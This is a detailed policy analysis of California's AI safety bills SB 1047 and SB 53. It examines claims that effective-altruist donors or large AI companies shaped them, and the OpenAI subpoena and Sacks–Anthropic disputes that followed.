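After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts to recommend a policy for the most advanced models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold, even though President Trump had revoked Biden's order that January. It dropped the $100 million cost test and the separate fine-tuning limits. Instead, a developer must count the compute from the original training plus any it later uses to fine-tune or otherwise modify the model.

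The main new test in SB 53 is revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the fullest duties apply only to developers that exceed the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute test publish a less detailed report. The Department of Technology can advise the legislature to change who is covered but can't change the definition, so SB 53 gives the state less flexibility than SB 1047 would have.

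The two laws would treat some developers very differently, as the invented examples below show.

| Developer | Under SB 1047 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with no revenue that spends $278 million on a 2 × 10^26 FLOP run | All duties | Less detailed report |
| Company with $5 billion in revenue that spends $83 million on a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run | No duties | Fullest duties |
| Company with $5 billion in revenue that spends $1 billion on a 7 × 10^26 FLOP run | All duties | Fullest duties |

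Falling prices would have taken the second company out of SB 1047, but they don't affect its duties under SB 53. SB 53's revenue test protects startups that have raised a lot of money but earned little, however much they spend on training. Venture investors have an interest in that because they fund many such companies. The test also addresses their 2024 complaint that safety rules would burden startups.

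It is unclear who lobbied for SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Investors benefit from it, but that is not evidence that they asked for it, and Wiener had been saying since May 2024 that he wanted to spare startups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure rather than the technical mandates the company had disliked in SB 1047, but its endorsement does not show that it proposed the threshold. For now, the threshold is harder to trace to a particular company than SB 1047's $10 million fine-tuning minimum.

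## The accusation that effective-altruist donors wrote the bill

By August 2024, Wiener had dropped the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the rule on uniform prices, but some opponents still described SB 1047 as the work of a few rich donors. They argued that a handful of people in effective altruism fund most of the organizations that study catastrophic risk from AI, and that these organizations supplied the bill's leading sponsor and many of its experts. As a result, they said, the bill addressed the disasters the donors fear and ignored harms that AI already causes.

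The accusation is partly right. Tallinn probably supplied most of the Action Fund's money in 2024, and the Action Fund helped draft the bill. But Wiener seems to have approached the Action Fund first, and the bill had supporters and provisions that the donors' beliefs don't explain.

### How the critics argued it

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made the financial part of the argument before the bill existed. In *2023*, a Techdirt article on that year's "AI panic", she used public grant data to estimate that effective-altruist organizations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. The Action Fund spent a total of about 0.5% of that sum in 2023 and 2024.

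She also wrote that Open Philanthropy had provided over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds. That figure is too high if FTX's money is counted. Open Philanthropy gave about 63 percent of the known grants to the charity from Open Philanthropy, FTX and Tallinn through 2023, or 93 percent if FTX is excluded. This barely weakens her wider point, since FTX's founder was also an effective-altruist donor.

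In June 2024 Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, argued against SB 1047 on From the New World, writing that California "risks becoming captured" by an extreme ideology that Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz had funded. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, written after the August amendments, he conceded that the bill had improved but claimed that it served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors". That claim is hard to reconcile with his warning in June that the bill would entrench large AI companies.

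The fullest version came that August in Dean Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Ball, who writes about AI policy, tried to explain why legislators had listened to such a small group. He argued that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, policymakers believed they were in a race to regulate AI but had little idea what the rules should be. People worried about extinction ran almost all the groups then working on AI policy, and legislators turned to them partly because no one else was offering advice.

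Ball wrote that these ideas soon met competition in Washington. The Senate held forums with more than 150 AI leaders from companies, universities and elsewhere, along with unions and the NAACP, and in May 2024 its working group largely advised against rushing into onerous rules for AI models. Sacramento had no such process, and Wiener turned to Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety, which Ball said drafted the bill "in all but name".

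Unlike simply pointing to the donors' wealth, Ball's explanation shows how a fairly small amount of money could have mattered, since the donors had paid for people to be available when few others were. But it fits the autumn of 2023 much better than the summer of 2024. By July, legislators were hearing from large companies, investors, startups and academics while they could still change the text.

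Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", but he meant that large technology companies would use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions. He did not mention effective-altruist donors. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, came closer to Chau and Ball's accusation. Fortune reported that he replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, some of them funded by Tallinn.

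### Open Philanthropy's network in Washington

The accusation had a precedent in federal politics. In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which investigated fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. More than a dozen AI fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and so did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI.

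Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also feared that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows and that it also funded people who did not share its concern about catastrophes. Horizon's director said the program did not screen for such beliefs. But Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it said the program valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the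 document is stronger evidence that the program preferred candidates with that interest than that it screened out others.

None of this happened in Sacramento, and SB 1047 contained no licensing system. But there may be an indirect connection through the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week. Biden signed his AI order that month, and SB 1047's compute threshold came from that order.

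If Matheny was right, donors may have affected the bill without dealing with Sacramento. But his remark is weak evidence, because heads of think tanks have good reason to claim influence, "informed" is vague, and the remark does not connect RAND with the threshold. A spokesman for RAND told Politico that its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions.

### Who approached whom

The claim that the Center for AI Safety wrote the bill rests largely on one interview. Ball referred readers to an earlier article in the online magazine Pirate Wires, in which Brandon Gorrell (2024) also wrote that the Action Fund had effectively drafted the bill. Gorrell's main evidence was a May 2024 podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel.

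Calvin said that Wiener had published a statement in 2023 of his intention to legislate, and then approached the three sponsors for help "fleshing that out". The Center for AI Safety had set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting the Center, which as a charity could do only limited lobbying. Asked who the author was, Calvin said the Action Fund gave technical advice, while Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went into the bill.

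Gorrell suggested that the last answer might be a matter of semantics, and he had a point. A senator's office without AI specialists depends heavily on whoever explains the technology, and a sponsor has good reason to credit the legislator. Alexander credited the sponsors with many of the bill's specifics, and Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* that the AI safety community had helped to craft it. There is therefore little dispute that the Action Fund helped draft the bill. But Calvin's account contradicts the idea that donors sent their employees to Sacramento to find a senator.

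Ball's own article also contains evidence that the Action Fund's side did not dictate the text. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules earlier in 2024 for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The bill's threshold was a thousand times higher in every version. An organization that controlled the drafting could have used its own number, unless it thought a bill with that threshold would never pass.

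Ball also attributed Wiener's loyalty to housing politics. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding. Ball put its donations to the movement at around $5 million, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Wiener had therefore worked for years with people whom Open Philanthropy also funded.

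That may have made introductions easier. But Wiener represents San Francisco, where housing is very expensive, and he needed no donor to make him care about it. A politician and a foundation can agree on two subjects without either persuading the other. To show influence, Ball would need evidence that Wiener changed his position on AI after the housing grants, or that anyone linked the two.

### Supporters and provisions the donors don't explain

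The bill's definition of critical harm closely matched the donors' concerns and left out every harm on Raji's list. But people outside effective altruism also worry about weapons and cyberattacks. Ball explains this by treating Biden's order and a bipartisan framework from four senators as further signs of "doomer" thinking, a dismissive term for the fear that AI could cause extinction. If every official who shares the concern is counted as influenced by the movement, independent agreement can never be evidence against the theory.

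Other parts of the bill, such as CalCompute and the rule on uniform prices, had little to do with extinction. As far as is known, neither of the other two sponsors had received money from effective-altruist donors when the campaign began.

Ball's claim that almost all relevant parties outside the effective-altruist community opposed the bill was wrong when he made it. The large union SEIU California and Consumer Watchdog had both registered in favor by July. Astral Codex Ten also lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as a backer. These organizations have their own members and income, and their reasons for distrusting technology companies have little to do with Moskovitz or Tallinn.

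Employees of AI companies are a more ambiguous case. More than a hundred of them supported the bill, and some took a risk by going against their employer's position. But Politico noted that effective altruism has adherents among key figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and some of the employees who supported the bill may have come to AI through the movement. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, endorsed the bill in his own name. His *In Support of SB 1047* is good evidence of what one informed person thought, but he had worked alongside OpenAI's safety researchers and knew their views.

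Supporters also appealed to public opinion. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes "widespread public support across the political spectrum" for SB 1047. Very few voters can have read the bill, so their answers to a poll would depend heavily on the pollster's summary. They would be more likely to support a bill described as making the richest companies test for catastrophes than one described as creating a state agency to fine software developers. A poll's funder and exact wording therefore matter at least as much as its percentages.

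A well-worded poll could show that many other people wanted the same thing as the donors, which is relevant to whether the donors steered policy away from the public interest, but it could not show who drafted the bill.

The large majorities in both houses are harder to dismiss than polls, because legislators heard from both sides. The Action Fund reported no campaign activity, so it had no contributions of its own to offer them. Many Democrats presumably voted for the bill out of deference to Wiener as a colleague, but that would reflect his influence rather than a donor's.

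### Gray Swan

The most concrete charge of self-interest concerned Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. The company operated in secret until July 2024, when it announced its launch and first two products, Shade and Cygnet.

Gorrell saw a conflict of interest. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and hire outside auditors, and Hendrycks, the head of one of the bill's sponsors, had a stake in Gray Swan, a company that might sell them what they needed. Gray Swan's methods could also have become the state's standard for judging whether a model was safe. Hendrycks had testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2, when the company was still secret. Unless he told the legislators about his stake, they had no easy way to learn of it.

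Hendrycks replied the day after the launch. He wrote that the bill's audits would check whether a developer had done what it said it did, much as an accounting firm would, and would not judge the quality of its tests. Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits, and as an adviser he took no part in any such work.

This did not satisfy Gorrell, who pointed out that an auditor would need data from a testing tool such as Shade. He also noted that Gray Swan's website called Hendrycks "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor" and that having no plan to sell audits did not rule out selling them later. He was right about the testing tools, because Hendrycks's reply addressed only audits, and every version of the bill would have required developers to run tests.

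The audit requirement is weak evidence of a scheme. The Assembly privacy committee made the audits mandatory only in June 2024, and at the time of the controversy they were not due to start until 2028. The market would also have been small, at least at first, because the bill covered few developers. Gray Swan already had a contract with the British government worth about £129,000, so it could find customers without SB 1047.

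Hendrycks then announced that he would divest. Ball reported this in August, before the Assembly's final vote, so the announcement came within about six weeks of Gray Swan's launch. Alexander estimates that the equity Hendrycks gave away was worth about $20 million, roughly eight times what the Action Fund spent that year. The estimate comes from an admirer, and a stake in such a young company is hard to value.

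Still, Hendrycks gave up his shares while the bill was on course to pass, and someone who had supported it mainly to get rich would have had little reason to do that. He acted only after the press coverage, and he had a real conflict of interest while he held the shares. But the conflict was his own, and nothing in Gorrell's account suggests that Tallinn or Open Philanthropy stood to gain from Gray Swan.

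### Whether donors can capture a law without profiting from it

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture does not obviously require the interest group to make money. Donors can want a policy as badly as a company wants a subsidy, and Stigler's argument that small, intensely interested groups have an advantage applies to them too.

Critics of the movement add that legislators have limited attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might get only "one shot" at AI before moving on. If so, whoever chose the subject of that attempt would gain a great deal. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, argues that human survival looks like a neutral goal because nobody opposes it, but that talk of survival draws attention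 to imagined catastrophes with huge numbers attached and away from immediate harms that are harder to count.

California in 2024 is a poor example of this crowding out. Legislators considered SB 1047 alongside AB 2930, on discrimination by AI systems, and AB 3211, on deepfakes. Ball quotes a European Union official, Gerard de Graaf, who estimated that the three bills together would cover 70 to 80 percent of what the EU's AI Act does. AB 2930 failed, but a Senate committee spent time narrowing it first.

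The case against calling this capture is that if SB 1047 had prevented a catastrophe, the donors would have shared the benefit with everyone else. Stigler's airlines, by contrast, gained from keeping competitors out, and their passengers paid for it. An accuser who counts any well-funded belief as a special interest would also have to count donors to environmental and civil rights campaigns and the backers of the think tanks that opposed SB 1047, so "capture" would mean little more than paying for advocacy the accuser dislikes.

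The donors did have some commercial stake, though. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn was an early investor. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy program officer, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023, although Levine said he had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

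Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go back into his philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal gain, but a more valuable Anthropic would still give him more to spend on the same causes. The investment is a poor explanation for SB 1047 because Anthropic had asked legislators to weaken the bill, so an investor trying to raise the company's value had no clear reason to pay for the original version. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

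On the evidence, "capture" is too strong a word for what the donors did, but the complaint about disclosure is better founded. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the public should know where advisers in Congress come from. The same argument applies to Sacramento. Neither federal nor state law required the Action Fund to tell Californians that one man was probably supplying most of its money. They could learn of his grants only because the Survival and Flourishing Fund chose to publish them.

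### The accusation after the veto

The argument about donors grew after SB 1047 failed. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that by November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. By then, Weiss-Blatt's estimate of the money behind the movement had doubled to more than $1 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found similar accusations still circulating the following April, along with the added charge that the movement promoted regulation that would favor Anthropic.

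OpenAI suspected a different billionaire, Elon Musk. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over its plan to become a for-profit business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Calvin had by then moved from the Action Fund to Encode to work on SB 53. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinnertime in August 2025 with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode.

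Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Documents OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|
| Musk's ties to Encode | Any role in founding it; any donation, loan or investment |
| Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute | Coordination or communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit |
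| Encode's funders | Every source, with amounts and dates |
| OpenAI's structure | Everything about its governance or changes to it |
| SB 53 | Everything about the bill or its possible effect on OpenAI |
| An open letter to OpenAI | Any involvement by Musk |
| Bids for OpenAI | Everything about the February 2025 offer or any other |

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had a competing commercial interest. He thought it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who pays them, as quoted by The Decoder.

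Calvin answered that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff and had nothing to do with SB 53. Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while the legislature was still debating the bill. Kwon denied this, saying OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. But a request for everything about SB 53 went well beyond Musk, and OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

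The closest known link between Musk and Encode is the Future of Life Institute, which gave Encode a grant after the veto of SB 1047. Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023 that Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of the institute's funds, without saying for which years. This does not establish that Musk paid for Encode's work.

Encode was one of at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). Another was the Midas Project, a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston in Oklahoma. OpenAI asked the group for its funding sources and for every document about OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said he would gladly have told the company that he had no money from Musk. When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute.

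The court had begun to limit OpenAI's discovery before most of this became public. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that in late August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked, for the time being, further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and Meta's role in it. The judge was responding to the overall scope of OpenAI's requests in the case and did not rule on Encode's objection. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to that objection, and in October Kwon wrote that discovery had closed with most of the company's questions unanswered.

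Musk lost the lawsuit on May 18, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found he had sued too late, the judge dismissed his claims, and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the jury decided the case on timing, its verdict did not address OpenAI's suspicions about who funded its critics.

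## The accusation that large AI companies wanted the bill

Other critics argued that the leading AI companies wanted safety rules because startups and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would find the rules harder to meet. If so, the largest companies should have supported SB 1047, and its costs should have fallen hardest on their smaller rivals.

The evidence mostly goes against both predictions. OpenAI, Google and Meta all resisted the bill, and most startups would never have trained a model large enough for it to cover. The evidence on Anthropic is less clear, because it came to favor the bill after legislators had made many of the changes it wanted, and two of the main safety donors had invested in the company.

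### The argument before the bill

Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) applies the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers to AI. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from startups and open-source competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on a podcast his firm sponsored.

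Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger.

The banks grew after the law, but not necessarily because of it. Leading AI companies have grown very fast without such a law. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 only near the end of that period.

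Andreessen also counted people as probable bootleggers if they received a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic". This stretches the idea a long way, because Yandle's bootleggers profited from the law itself, while a researcher with a grant to study AI risk gets paid whether or not a bill passes. Public alarm may help such researchers raise money, but by that standard anyone a venture capital firm pays to argue against regulation is a bootlegger too. *The Precautionary Empire*, since published by his firm, a16z, makes a similar charge against advocacy groups, saying that their work often helps entrench incumbents.

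The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* went further and described a "hidden hand of Big Tech" working through trade associations and well-funded new nonprofits. The claim about trade associations fits SB 1047 poorly, since TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce all opposed the bill. Andrew Ng was vaguer, writing after the veto in *A victory for innovation and open source* that "some segments of society" still had incentives to pass laws like SB 1047.

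### What the large companies did

OpenAI came out against the bill on August 21, 2024, a week before the Assembly's final vote. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because the risk of AI-assisted weapons was a matter of national security. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, because OpenAI did not object to the thresholds, the audits or the penalties. It did object to giving the Attorney General and the new board responsibility for weapons risks, but that objection would apply to almost any state law on the subject.

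The three federal bills that OpenAI endorsed in the letter don't fit the theory that it opposed a state law because it hoped for a federal one that would keep out competitors more effectively. By OpenAI's description, one supported the US AI Safety Institute, one widened access to resources for AI research and one paid for AI education. The second would have helped people who could not afford their own computing power.

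Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta wrote that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to developing and deploying AI, according to ThePrint. In mid-August, The Nation (2024) reported that none of the major AI companies supported the bill and that Google and Meta had taken "unusually strong positions against it". Other companies let trade associations speak for them or asked legislators to weaken the bill further.

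The bill's design may help explain this. Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete that a licensing system might favor established companies, but SB 1047 relied on liability. Under licensing, newcomers have to wait for permission while incumbents keep selling. Liability gives incumbents no such head start, and a company with many users and a lot of money has more to lose in court.

Anthropic, whose position changed over the summer, told legislators on July 23 that it did not support the bill as written. It said the science of AI safety was too young for the state to enforce fixed standards, and that applying its own safety policy to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. It also asked for the opposite of what a company hoping to burden small rivals would want. It warned that the proposed Frontier Model Division might harm startups and independent developers, and it wanted the state to be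 able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

By August 21, legislators had adopted many of Anthropic's requests. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. He still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". He did not explicitly ask Newsom to sign the bill.

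A more cynical reading is that Anthropic wanted the law to impose its own practices on everyone else. It already had a safety policy similar to the protocols in the bill, so a company starting from nothing would have had to spend more to comply. In his letter to Newsom, Amodei complained that some companies had not adopted such policies, but he named Google and OpenAI among those that had. Both would have had the same advantage, and neither supported the bill. The companies that would have had to change the most were other developers of very large models, not the small rivals in Andreessen's account.

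Elon Musk's support for the bill also fits the theory poorly, because he was not protecting an incumbent. His company, xAI, was young and trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, and the bill would have covered its next model, Grok 3. Musk had a long-running feud with OpenAI and may have liked the idea of a law that constrained it, but the same law would have constrained xAI.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google proved the theory of a big-company plot "exactly wrong". That slightly overstates the case, because a company can criticize a bill in public and privately welcome it. But anyone who believes Google or OpenAI did this needs evidence from inside the company, since everything both companies said publicly contradicts it.

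### Who would have borne the costs

Andreessen Horowitz set out the startups' case in its August 2 letter to Wiener. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, so it knew the industry well and stood to lose if the bill hurt those developers.

It called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even early-stage startups routinely spent more than that on training, and several of its own companies had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and startups also spend the money they raise on staff, failed experiments and other models. Even a model that cost $100 million to train would have been covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, which no company was known to have done at the time.

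The letter also warned that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the number of such models would probably triple within a year. This misread the bill, which applied that threshold to fine-tuning a model it already covered. The compute figures for the three models, Google's Gemini Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, were for their original training, which had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On the published estimates, the bill would have covered none of them.

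The firm argued more broadly that training runs were growing quickly, citing an estimate that their compute rose 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a startup whose largest model used 10^24 FLOP in 2024 would have passed 10^26 in a little over three years. But the bill would have covered the startup only if the model also cost more than $100 million to train, and falling computing prices would have kept many such companies below that.

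Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the bill would have left the duties for lightly modified models with the original developer. A startup that adapted Meta's model to answer customers' questions would not have had to write a safety protocol or hire an auditor.

The firm had a stronger argument about legal costs. Large companies have what it called "armies of lawyers", while startups pay for outside counsel. If complying with the bill cost every covered developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 5 percent of the computing budget of a company that spent $100 million on training, but only 0.5 percent for one that spent $1 billion. The bill would therefore have been a heavier burden for a startup just above the threshold than for Google. The penalties were fairer in this respect, because they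 rose with the cost of training.

Very few startups would have been in that position, and those that were would have had at least $100 million to spend on one model. The complaint matters more if one of them might have become a serious competitor to OpenAI or Google, but even then the cost of computing would have been a much larger obstacle than the cost of compliance.

The bill could also have indirectly hurt many more companies. In a joint letter with other trade groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Assembly members that the bill's impact "goes far beyond 'Big Tech'" (CCIA (2024)). When CCIA and its allies requested a veto in September, they repeated Meta's warning about open models and added that businesses would lose the chance to build on the latest ones (CCIA (2024)). Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if a court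 ordered its developer to shut it down. Amodei's letter to Newsom confirms that the August amendments did not remove that risk.

SB 1047 could most plausibly have helped large AI companies at the expense of small ones by leading Meta to stop giving away its best models. Some startups would then have had to pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access to theirs. But as far as anyone knew, the bill would not have covered any open model available in 2024, so startups would have lost only future models. OpenAI and Google also fought the bill, which is strange if sellers of closed models expected to gain from it.

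### What policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) studied how companies try to influence AI policy in general, using 17 anonymous interviews from January and February 2024. The interviewees were experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

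| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials toward certain problems and solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research and supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or promoting favorable ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for executives and engineers |
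| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money, speaking invitations and similar favors |

Most of the experts feared that companies would use these channels to get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars. The other thought AI companies had not yet succeeded commercially and so weren't trying to keep out competitors. That reason is now out of date, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026.

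The study also makes it less likely that the large companies secretly wanted SB 1047. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If the large companies had attacked the bill in public while hoping it would pass, they would have been doing the opposite.

The form of industry influence most relevant to SB 1047 is agenda-setting. One expert said that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". The protocols the bill required looked a lot like those policies. The leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, which later resisted the bill, may therefore have influenced it before any of them wrote to a legislator.

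The study's sample was small, the prepared list probably affected the answers, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 only partway through the interviews. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, so critics of the safety movement may trust the study less. The study also questions whether companies are sincere when they make accusations of capture in their own interest, and cites Andreessen's essay as an example. Most of the experts did not think anyone had captured American AI policy.

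### The donors' stakes in Anthropic

Some critics connect Anthropic to the bill through its early investors Moskovitz and Tallinn, and through Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. On this theory, the donors paid for a safety campaign that would make their Anthropic shares more valuable by holding back the company's competitors.

Critics also name FTX as an investor. But FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so when Wiener introduced the bill, the company's founder no longer controlled its assets, and any gains would have gone to its creditors.

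Tallinn had the clearest conflict of interest, because he probably supplied most of the Action Fund's money in 2024. But if the Action Fund had been working for Anthropic, the two should have wanted the same bill. In July, the Action Fund was promoting a version that Anthropic refused to support. A month later, Amodei publicly criticized the campaign Tallinn had helped to fund, telling Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

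Moskovitz's promise to put any returns into his philanthropy answers the charge of personal greed, but the possible conflict of interest has grown since 2024. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 0.1 percent stake would be worth $965 million, about 400 times what the Action Fund spent in 2024. A donor who still holds shares and pays for campaigns on AI policy now has a much stronger reason to disclose both.

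### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

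Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of startups and had no reason to harm them. He also pointed to SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed that September, and said the company had proposed an early version of the exemption for developers with revenue below $500 million.

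Anthropic's own account is the best available evidence of where SB 53's revenue threshold came from, though the company gave it while under attack. If it is accurate, Anthropic asked California to regulate smaller competitors less strictly. Amodei overstated the exemption when he said the law applied only to the very largest companies, because smaller developers that pass the compute threshold still have to publish a report, though a less detailed one.

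The accusation of capture may have influenced what Anthropic was willing to support. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei thought SB 53 struck a good balance, partly because it treated large and small developers differently. He added that Anthropic wanted to avoid both holding back competitors and being accused of it.

Sacks had a point about Anthropic's influence on state regulation. The company had opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. But Anthropic was not "principally responsible" for regulation in California. Wiener and the sponsors had been promoting SB 1047 for months before Anthropic proposed its amendments, and SB 53 grew out of recommendations from experts Newsom had appointed.

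Reuters reported that Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge that August on the podcast he co-hosts. In a post responding to comments on the podcast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the amount of computing power it requires. Sacks then warned on X that an AI regulator would make companies wait in line for approval and would handicap the United States against China.

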